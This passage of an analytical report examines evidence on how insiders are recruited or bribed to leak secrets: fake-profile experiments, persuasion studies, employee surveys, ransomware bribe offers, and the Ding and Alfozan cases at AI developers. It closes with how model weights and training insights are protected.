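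## Experiments, surveys and recorded bribe offers

In experiments, researchers know how many people they approached and how many refused, which outsiders almost never learn about real recruitment. But researchers cannot ethically test the whole process, because that would mean tempting people into a serious crime without their consent. Instead, they have tested single steps, such as accepting a stranger's contact request, agreeing to a second favour after a first, or reporting a suspicious message. The evidence on bribes comes mostly from surveys and from a few cases in which the terms of a criminal's offer became public.

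### Fake profiles

In 2010 Thomas Ryan, co-founder of Provide Security, revealed that he had invented a US Navy analyst called Robin Sage and given her attractive photographs, degrees from MIT and accounts on three social networks. In less than a month she connected with some 300 people from the American military, intelligence agencies, contractors and security firms, according to IT World Canada's *Fake femme fatale shows social network risks*. Some asked her to review documents or showed interest in hiring her, although her profile said she was 25 and had ten years of professional experience.

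Ryan counted 226 connections to the fake Robin Sage profile on Facebook, 206 on LinkedIn and 204 on Twitter. He didn't say how many requests he sent, and some people contacted Sage first, so the test gives no acceptance rate. Dark Reading's *'Robin Sage' Profile Duped Military Intelligence, IT Security Pros* counts about 300 LinkedIn connections, including people who later left. Only 148 remained by the time of the article. Ryan thought Sage's looks explained her success, and 82% of her connections were men, but most people in those professions were men anyway, and he had no second profile with a plainer photograph for comparison. He never connected with anyone from the CIA or FBI. Graduates of MIT and of her supposed school were also hard to fool, because they expected to remember her.

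Nobody had agreed to take part. Ryan said the connections gave him access to e-mail and bank accounts. Facebook closed both his account and Sage's.

A later test at a US government agency used a better biography. The testers mentioned an invented woman, "Emily Williams", on several websites, posted in her name on MIT forums and claimed that the agency had hired her. She had more than 55 Facebook connections within 15 hours, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *US agency employees let invented woman expert into the network*.

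NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tested soldiers during a military exercise in 2018 (Bay and Biteniece, 2019, *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel*). The researchers joined the exercise's red team, the group that plays the enemy, and spent three to four weeks preparing fake Facebook pages, closed groups and five false accounts, four of which impersonated real members of the armed forces. They identified every member of certain units and located several battalions. All the soldiers they directly deceived gave them phone numbers, e-mail addresses and pictures of equipment.

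That is a success rate of 100%, but the number it is based on is unpublished because the centre kept its exact methods and their success secret. Business Insider reported that the team identified 150 soldiers for $60, or 40 cents per soldier, not counting weeks of staff time. According to VOA, at least two soldiers left their posts to meet a woman whose profile on the dating app Tinder was fake. The researchers stored no personal data, which protected the soldiers but makes the results harder to check.

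Facebook or its users stopped three of the four accounts impersonating real people within about a day, but Facebook never suspended the account of the invented person. Five accounts are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that an invented person's account would last longer, since she has no colleagues to notice a duplicate.

A much larger experiment, on racial discrimination, measured the acceptance rate that these tests lack. For *LinkedOut?*, Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill (2023) created more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles of young American business graduates, with AI-generated photographs. About 20,000 users each received two requests, four weeks apart. They accepted 26% of requests from white profiles and 23% from Black profiles. A university ethics committee had approved the study.

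The researchers then changed the apparent race of the person in half of the profile photographs and asked their new contacts for career advice. Contacts of the altered profiles were no more likely than the others to block the profile or break the connection. People apparently pay little attention to strangers after accepting them as contacts.

Roughly a quarter of ordinary users will therefore accept a connection request from a stranger who offers nothing special. Engineers with security training may accept fewer, and a headhunter with a well-paid job may do better. Accepting is also free, lawful and easy to undo, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many people would take later steps. Button, Shepherd and Jung surveyed 2,000 British professionals about connection requests in *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, and found no previous research on the use of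 fake profiles to recruit people. Of the respondents, 77% had received requests from strangers and more than half did not feel confident of spotting a fake, according to the University of Portsmouth's press release about the survey, *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025). The release also calls fake profiles a leading cause of security breaches, which a survey of this kind cannot establish.

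### Small favours and larger ones

Psychologists can use harmless requests to test whether a small favour leads to a larger one, and they have done so for decades. This foot-in-the-door effect is the main experimental support for the commitment principle in Burkett's RASCLS. In the first experiment, in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men search their cupboards for two hours. About 53% of those who had already answered a short survey agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not been contacted before.

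Later studies found smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the early experiments and found a correlation of r = 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agree, this correlation means that 58.5% of those who did the first favour agree, compared with 41.5% of the others. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment and found that in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

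Even a small effect could be valuable to a recruiter. An effect of r = 0.17 roughly doubles the odds of agreeing. In the invented campaign used earlier to explain yield, doubling the odds would raise the share of paid writers who hand over protected information from 5% to 9.5% and cut the cost per source from $34,000 to about $18,000.

But the effect may not carry over to espionage. Dillard and colleagues found that it requires a prosocial topic, such as helping a charity, and depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive. The usual explanation is that people who do a favour start to see themselves as helpful. Fake consultancies pay for the first report, so the person who writes it can put the favour down to the money instead.

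The newest analysis gives even less support to the idea that one bad act leads to another. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined 217 results from experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good, and 132 in which the first act was bad. Charitable foot-in-the-door requests had an effect of 0.44 in Hedges' g (the difference between two groups in standard deviations), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.21. People did not reliably go on to behave badly after a bad act under any of the conditions studied. In studies that gave them a chance to do something good, they did more of it (g = 0.27), as if to make up for the bad act.

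Good acts also sometimes led to bad ones (effect size g = 0.25), perhaps because people felt they had earned some leeway. Several well-known experiments on this "moral licensing" have failed to replicate. If the effect is real, a recruiter might do better to make an engineer feel generous than to get her to break a small rule.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) contradicts gradual commitment more directly. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so straight away than after engaging in minor corruption. The payoffs were the same, so a larger reward can't explain the difference.

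These results weaken Burkett's claim that experiments support him, but they are also weak evidence against him. Laboratory participants don't risk prison and usually decide within minutes, while Zacharski spent about a year recruiting William Bell. Participants can also stop at any point without consequences. Hanna, the invented coatings engineer, could no longer do so once she had shared things she shouldn't have, and an ethical experiment can't put anyone in that position.

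### What employees say they would sell

Surveys can cover crimes that experiments cannot test, but most of the widely quoted ones come from companies that sell protection against insiders. FF News' *45% of office workers would sell their firm's corporate information* reports a survey by the security firm Deep Secure. About 25% of respondents said £1,000 would tempt them, and 5% said they would give company information away for free.

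Such answers suffer from hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Someone who ticks a box for £1,000 isn't dealing with a real buyer or risking her job, so her answer may exaggerate her willingness. She may also have outdated prices in mind. Other people will hide their willingness because they are ashamed of it or doubt that the survey is anonymous, which biases the result the other way.

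Research on a related technique, door-in-the-face, gives a rough idea of how far agreeing to a request and carrying it out can differ. The technique is to make a large request and then a smaller one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a correlation between the technique and compliance of 0.14 when researchers record whether people say yes, and 0.08 when they record whether people do what was asked.

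Questions about past behaviour avoid hypothetical bias but can cause other problems. Cifas, a British non-profit fraud prevention service that also sells training, published *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026). The headline is wrong, because the 13% are people who had sold their login details to a former colleague in the past year or knew someone who had. The sample was 2,000 employees of companies with at least 1,000 staff, according to Malwarebytes' *1 in 8 employees have sold company logins or know someone* (2026). Suppose each respondent would know if any of 50 colleagues had sold a login. Then 13% would say yes even if only about one employee in 360 had done so.

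Cifas also found that 13% considered such a sale justifiable, rising to 43% of top executives and 81% of business owners. The figure for owners is surprising because they would be approving the sale of access to their own firms. A sample of employees at large companies can include only a few owners, so a handful of careless answers may explain it.

Other surveys asked about offers received. The software company Hitachi ID, now Bravura Security, commissioned a 2021 poll of 100 IT and security executives, in which 48% said that criminals had approached them or their employees for help with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data for ransom. In the next poll the figure was 65%, according to Bravura Security's *The Rising Insider Threat*. Most of the offers were for $500,000 or less, as Sims reports in *Most IT executives and employees in the US have been asked to*.

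Experts quoted in SC Media's *Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?* thought the earlier figure was already too high. Jon DiMaggio argued that if approaches were so common, there should be many more arrests and known cases. His objection would be weaker if nearly everyone approached refused. The percentages also count companies rather than employees. An executive at a firm with 5,000 staff would answer yes if one of them had received an offer, so even an accurate 65% could mean a very small risk for each employee.

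### Offers to Tesla, Coinbase and BBC staff

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, whom he had met years earlier, and then flew to the United States to see him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) describes an offer of $1 million, payable after the employee had put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI monitored later conversations. The gang behind the offer hoped to extort $4 million from Tesla, according to Fortune (2020).

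Kriuchkov was arrested in August, about six weeks after his first message, and pleaded guilty the following March. A judge sentenced him to ten months, most of which he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 towards Tesla's investigation. Butler Eagle's *Failed Tesla hack ends in Russian's expulsion* (2021) puts the offer at $500,000, half the amount in the Justice Department's announcement. Either sum would be several years' pay for most factory employees.

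The BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, received a similar offer in July 2025. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, he describes a message from someone who claimed to represent the ransomware group Medusa and offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his computer. The recruiter soon raised the offer to 25%, which they said would be worth millions, and offered a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin (about $55,000). Tidy played along after consulting an editor. When he stalled, the gang flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one, and the BBC cut off his access to its systems as a precaution. The gang apologised that evening and repeated the offer, but deleted its account when he stopped answering.

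The recruiter told Tidy he would be surprised how many employees provided access, and named two hacked companies where he said insiders had helped. He was trying to make the crime seem normal, so the claim is poor evidence of how many employees agree to help.

In May 2025 Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, said hackers had obtained customer data by bribing support staff outside the United States and had then demanded $20 million. Coinbase estimated that the incident could cost it up to $400 million, and a former support agent was arrested in India that December, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

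Most of the details come from a lawsuit against TaskUs, the contractor that employed some of the staff, and nobody has proved them in court. The complaint alleges that one employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). A filing quoted by the news site BeInCrypto alleges that criminals had run "a campaign of outreach" to recruit TaskUs staff. According to an article on the exchange MEXC, the criminals allegedly paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's details on a screen and at least $500,000 in all, about as much as 100 employees in India earn in a year. On those figures, an employee earned at most about $5,000 a year, so $200 was about two weeks' pay.

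The complaint's figures are hard to reconcile. It also alleges that the Indore employee sometimes took 200 photographs a day, which would have earned her $40,000. At that rate, payments would have reached $500,000 in less than two weeks, but the scheme allegedly went on for months. Such days may have been rare, the criminals may not have paid for every photograph, or the total may have been much larger than the stated minimum.

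Security firms have reported other offers. In 2021 an attacker offered 40% of a $1 million ransom to a researcher posing as an employee, according to a blog post by Digital Guardian. This is an ethical way to study recruitment because it is the recruiter who is deceived. Later that year, one of a company's longest-serving employees answered a ransomware group's advert on a hacking forum and agreed to help, as the consultancy Kroll reports in *Insider Threat Indicators and Detection* (2022).

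| Target | Offer | When the money was due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla employee, 2020 | $1 million, or $500,000 by another account | After the malware was installed | Reported it |
| Researcher posing as an employee, 2021 | 40% of a $1 million ransom | After a successful attack | No real insider involved |
| Long-serving employee, 2021 | Cash for access | Not given | Agreed |
| TaskUs support staff, 2024–2025 (alleged) | $200 per photograph | For each photograph | Some agreed |
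| BBC reporter, 2025 | 25% of a ransom, with a $55,000 deposit | Mostly after a successful attack | Played along, then refused |

The largest offers failed, while payments of $200 at a time allegedly worked. Low pay probably made the TaskUs offer more attractive, but trust may also have mattered. An insider who is offered a million dollars by a criminal can't be sure of receiving it. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told SC Media of a ransomware gang that never paid its insider, who was caught. An employee who is promised $200 for one photograph can find out whether the buyer pays after handing over only that photograph. Medusa's deposit was also an attempt to show that the buyer would pay.

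Five cases are too few to settle this. Small bribes may fail much more often than they do in the table, because small offers that employees delete go unreported.

### Training and reporting

Employers can't easily control who makes offers, but they may be able to get employees to report more of them. In the MITRE experiment, no more than 39% of employees reported even the most blatant message. In *Think before you link*, a British awareness campaign, NPSA tells staff to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the threat it poses, report it to their security manager and remove it from their network.

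The published results mostly measure how many people saw the advice. Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) describes a short LinkedIn advertising run that received over 85,000 views, but the number of views doesn't show how many people reported a suspicious approach. The Portsmouth researchers conclude that leaving people to police themselves isn't working well, because a quarter of British professionals are unprepared. But to judge the campaign, they would need to compare people who had seen its advice with similar people who had not.

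The fake-profile tests offer some indirect evidence. Several people doubted Robin Sage and tried to verify her identity, but according to We Are The Mighty's *This white-hat hacker catfished a bunch of defense information security experts*, nobody raised a real alarm. Eight years later, the armed forces in the NATO exercise reported several fake accounts and circulated a warning about one page. Bay and Biteniece attribute this to the public debate about social media abuse. They may be right, but soldiers on exercise also expect an enemy and have a chain of command to report to.

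Ease of reporting probably matters too. Tidy talked to the gang for three days before deciding to consult the BBC's security team. It was a Sunday, so he planned to wait until the next morning, and he called only after the login requests began. Tidy was a reporter researching a story, not a typical employee, but someone who feels embarrassed or tempted has even more reason to wait.

When a recruiter contacts many colleagues, even a low reporting rate can expose him. If he approaches 20 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 88%. At TaskUs, the alleged thefts continued from September 2024 until January 2025. If the outreach was as broad as the complaint suggests, hardly anyone reported it, or nobody acted on the reports. The employees may also have influenced one another, since a worker whose friends are taking the money is less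 likely to report an offer.

An employer could test this by giving training or a simpler reporting button to a random half of its staff, sending everyone the same fake approach and counting the reports. Detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 39% to 49% would require nearly 400 people in each group, which is feasible for a large company. The test would not show whether employees who have already taken money from a real recruiter would come forward. Their decision may depend more on whether they expect to keep their jobs than on the reporting button.

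## Documented incidents at AI developers

The public record contains little about covert approaches to staff at AI developers. A jury has convicted one engineer, Linwei Ding of Google, of stealing trade secrets. A second engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, is awaiting trial for allegedly recording conversations. Prosecutors have not charged either man with working for an intelligence service. The rest of the record consists of news reports, many based on unnamed sources, and guesses by people who believe that spies are already inside these companies.

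### Proved: Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts everything he transferred at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

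The trade secrets concerned the machines that train AI models, and the seven categories in the indictment did not include model weights. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the documents. He was testifying on Ding's behalf, but his point is fair, since much of what makes such a system work is known to the people who built it and not written down.

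The Wire China followed the trial and describes how Ding's job offer came about. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages on the Chinese app WeChat with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. He sent Li a CV in May 2021, and Li put him in touch with six companies. Meituan thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips, and another company worried that his knowledge was too specific to Google. Li arranged a video call for 5 May 2022 with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Ding made his first upload, of 129 files, on 21 May. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and company stock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

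None of this shows that anyone recruited Ding covertly. Yuan used his own name, and Rongshu was a real company with a real vacancy and funding from the payments firm Ant Group. Google did not know about the job because Ding hid it. Prosecutors did not identify any intelligence officer or intermediary, and no published evidence shows anyone asking Ding for files before he began copying them.

The closest thing to such a request came in August 2022, when Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal network and suggested that he tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding, who was still working at Google, replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Yuan's messages could have come from an intelligence officer or from any founder who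 had just hired an executive from a famous firm. In Carnegie Mellon's classification of malicious insiders, Ding would belong at most with the few whom competitors recruited or induced.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds start-ups. Prosecutors alleged that he sent it a video presenting Google's technology as his own, and that he invented a reference from a Google vice president he had never met. Apart from that video, there is little sign that anything he took reached anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files, although The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, states that he gave the stolen material to China. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI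 Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

In late 2023 Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The prosecution used this application and his meetings that autumn with state-owned companies to argue that he had stolen the files to benefit the Chinese government. In January 2026 the jury agreed and convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

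Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. Ding had stopped the main uploads by early May 2023, months before he met the state-owned companies or applied to the talent programme, and the judge did not think these later plans could prove what he had intended earlier. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). The theft convictions stand for now. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts (KSAT, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

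On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an additional fine of $25,000, while Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* reports $2,500. Ding's lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Those losses may well matter more than the prison term to an engineer weighing an offer.

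In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of his company in return for capital. Both statements could be true if the affiliate never provided the capital.

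Google caught Ding mainly because he publicised his start-up and his experience at Google. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files and questioned him by video. He was in China, while an intern scanned his badge at the office in California. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. About three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had pitched a start-up at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. Google searched his history only after this tip, and found a year of uploads.

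### Charged: Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with acting for a foreign state or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account that follows is based mostly on prosecutors' allegations.

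Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) and an Israeli news report, Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, give most of the early dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September 2026 | Alfozan allegedly asks a workplace AI tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where outside partners meet staff |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder |
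| About 28 September | He allegedly installs a device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room |
| About 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | A camera films him looking behind the television, and security staff find a second device in a bag with his wallet |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him |
| 19 October | A judge refuses bail |
| 24 November | The same judge allows his release on a $1 million bond |
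| 20 January 2027 | Trial due to begin, though the defence plans to ask for a delay |

The amount of audio suggests that the recording began before 28 September. In November, prosecutors said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of it and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays the Financial Times. A single device can record at most 48 hours in two days, so he had either placed it earlier or used another one. At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

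The alleged link to Saudi Arabia comes from several filings. Prosecutors say that Alfozan frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the royal told him about a new Saudi AI project, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning he fully agreed. But he said he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested.

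As prosecutors describe them, these messages are open job offers. The royal did not pose as a consultant and wanted Alfozan to leave OpenAI, whereas an intelligence service recruiting him as an agent would normally want him to stay. The reported messages contain no request for recordings or documents. In the Twitter case, a Saudi official paid an employee for users' data, but prosecutors have not alleged any such payment here.

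Other allegations are harder to explain by a job offer. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly used OpenAI's tools to look for details of the company's meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He allegedly looked up a visit by ministry officials on 9 September and afterwards tried to find out what colleagues had written about it. He was also in contact with the ministry, including the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco that month. The contact alone proves little, because officials had an obvious reason to meet OpenAI's only Saudi employee, whom the Saudi press had praised as a technology pioneer. The alleged searches for internal information about the same officials are more suspicious, though he could also have been trying to learn what his next employer was negotiating.

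At the bail hearing in October, prosecutors argued that the former OpenAI engineer would flee. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, and after his arrest his wife and infant son flew there on tickets that a member of the Saudi military had paid for. The defence offered his assets and the backing of the Saudi consulate as security, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Denies Former OpenAI Engineer Bail Despite $1 Million Asset Pledge* (2026), but Judge Alex Tse denied bail.

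By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. His lawyer wrote in a motion for release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), that prosecutors had "found no new evidence" for either theory. Tse said there was no spy story before him and released Alfozan with an ankle monitor and a curfew. His lawyers described him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm.

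Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume they had finished investigating. At the hearing, one prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier concession. He may have had permission to hold the material, in which case having it would not be theft. If so, the trial will depend on the recordings and may never establish whom, if anyone, they were for.

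OpenAI said it had no sign that its model weights, source code or customer data had been compromised or stolen, according to *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, a report on the Greek site Dnews that relays the BBC. The statement does not cover conversations in the meeting room where an employee is accused of planting a recording device. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and a recording could be valuable to a negotiator or an investor who would have no use for model weights.

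### Reported: briefings, romance and Jensen Huang

After Alfozan's arrest, the Wall Street Journal described how AI developers brief their staff. The article opens with a training scenario in which a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and turns out to be a spy. The offer of sex or romance is also a training scenario, and neither is known to have happened. OpenAI illustrates the risk of such offers with a story in which spies sent a blonde woman with champagne, then a red-haired woman, and then a young man to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia.

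People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that OpenAI advises employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case somebody has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The briefings are good evidence of what security teams worry about. They don't show how many employees have met a spy at a playground, and people who retell a vivid scenario can easily turn it into a reported incident.

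There is slightly more evidence for the claims about seduction in Silicon Valley. In October 2025 The Times of London reported that Chinese and Russian operatives were using romance to obtain American technology secrets. Its main named source was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, which advises American companies on risks in China. He said he was getting large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from the same type of attractive young Chinese woman, and that two women had tried to get into a conference in Virginia on the risks of Chinese investment. An unnamed former counter-intelligence official described a Russian woman who had married an American colleague at an aerospace company, apparently to get close to people working on military space technology.

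Mulvenon described approaches to himself and to a conference, and he turned the women away. Romance swindlers send similar LinkedIn requests, so the messages alone don't show that an intelligence service was behind them. The aerospace story would be serious if true, but readers cannot check it, and it does not concern an AI developer. Intelligence services do use romance to recruit sources, though few of East Germany's West German sources were motivated by affection.

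Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. According to NPR, its board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Newsweek reported in December that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, although members of Congress intend to keep investigating. Even if the suspicion about the person were correct, it would not show that anyone asked Huang for secrets or that he disclosed any.

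### China's fears about its own AI staff

Chinese officials have similar worries about the United States. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling there. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal information about China's progress, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and explain afterwards whom they had met. The following month The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn wide attention that January, could no longer travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.

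In September 2024, China's Ministry of State Security, Xu Yanjun's former employer, also publicly warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might pose as scholars or consultants and try to win them over through job adverts or romance. The Five Eyes services gave much the same warning about China two years later, but didn't mention romance.

When Chinese authorities hold an engineer's passport, they make it harder for the CIA to meet her but also harder for her to take a job in California, and the reports don't establish which matters more to them. These travel limits therefore show that China values these people highly, but they are poor evidence that foreign services have recruited any of them. Researchers who stay at home also miss conversations in which they might have learned more than they gave away.

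### Lawsuits between rival firms

American AI companies accuse one another of taking secrets far more often than they accuse a foreign state. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that a man named Liu downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files. Liu also allegedly told another employee, Peng, which files to take when she left Apple for OpenAI, and helped her copy them without alerting the security team (Fortune, 2026). xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI.

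If Apple's allegation is true, one insider induced another to take protected files, much as John Walker recruited his friend and his son. But both would have known where Peng was going to work, and no foreign government is involved, so such disputes should be excluded from any count of covert approaches. They still matter for security because an engineer willing to carry files to a new employer in the same city might also carry them to one in Beijing, as Ding apparently planned to do. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* makes the related point that without the espionage counts, Ding's is a serious but ordinary theft case.

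### Asserted: spies already inside the laboratories

Several well-known people have said that foreign spies have already penetrated AI developers. In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that he assumed China had fully penetrated every American AI laboratory and was receiving nightly downloads of their research and code, because the laboratories had nothing like the security of the Manhattan Project. The assumption supported his argument for publishing AI models openly, since there is no point in guarding secrets that have already been stolen. Poor security shows that theft would be easy, not that it has happened, and good security would not rule it out, given how many sources the Soviet Union had inside the Manhattan Project.

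Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more cautious in March 2025. He said that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code, and that he was sure people were trying to steal them and might be succeeding. He is better placed than Andreessen to know about attempts, but he gave no examples.

The only estimate of how many spies go uncaught comes from Randy Watt, who runs a firm that does security assessments for companies. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," he told the Wall Street Journal after Alfozan's arrest. This implies that companies catch about one spy in seven. Watt gave no basis for the figure, and nobody has shown that Alfozan was a spy.

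The public record provides only a weak test of such claims. It contains no proven case of an intelligence service covertly recruiting an insider at an AI developer. Suppose there are six such recruits, each with a one-in-seven chance of having been publicly exposed by now. The chance that none would have been exposed is (6/7)⁶, or about 40%, so the absence of proven cases is little evidence against Watt's guess. With 20 recruits, that chance would fall below 5%. If each recruit had only a 3% chance of exposure, it would take 99 recruits to bring it below 5%.

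The lower figure may be more realistic. AI developers have been major targets for only a few years, and an arrest can come years after the spying, as it did in Abouammo's case. A company that discovers a spy may also prefer to dismiss him quietly, as the Dutch authorities chose to break up a Russian network without a trial. The absence of proven recruits is therefore some evidence against intelligence services having hundreds of them, but almost none against their having a few.

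The two criminal cases are also a poor guide to what such recruits would be like. Ding advertised his connection with Google to an audience of investors, and prosecutors say Alfozan left a recorder in the same bag as his identity card. A recruit with a competent handler would avoid both mistakes. Refused approaches, if they are recorded at all, would appear only in the companies' own security reports, so a first estimate of how often approaches to AI staff succeed would have to start there.

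## How far the older patterns apply to AI developers

Nobody has publicly proved that an intelligence service recruited an insider at an AI developer, so any estimate of how often such approaches succeed must rest on older cases. AI researchers resemble William Bell and the Los Alamos physicists in some ways, but their secrets, pay, careers and beliefs differ, and each difference could change the success rate.

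### What there is to steal

Model weights are hard for one insider to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) puts the size of the most advanced models in the terabytes and points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the file. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them. If the limit were, for example, one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days.

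The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light since. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, so whether there has been a confirmed theft depends on whether leaks count.

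Training methods are much easier to pass on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these need tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that even some of the most important could leak through a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

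Such insights can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a developer without the past year's insights would need about 2.8 times as much computing power for the same result. A training run that costs $100 million with the insights would cost about $280 million without them. An adversary could pay an insider far more than fake consultancies usually offer and still save money.

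The best reason to expect a higher yield than in the older cases is that an AI researcher can give away a secret over dinner, perhaps without realising it. Bell had to photograph documents and take the film to Austria. But the yield is higher only if a single disclosure counts as success, because a researcher who says too much once hasn't agreed to work for the adversary. The adversary also needs the computing power, data and engineers to use what it learns, and some insights lose their value within weeks.

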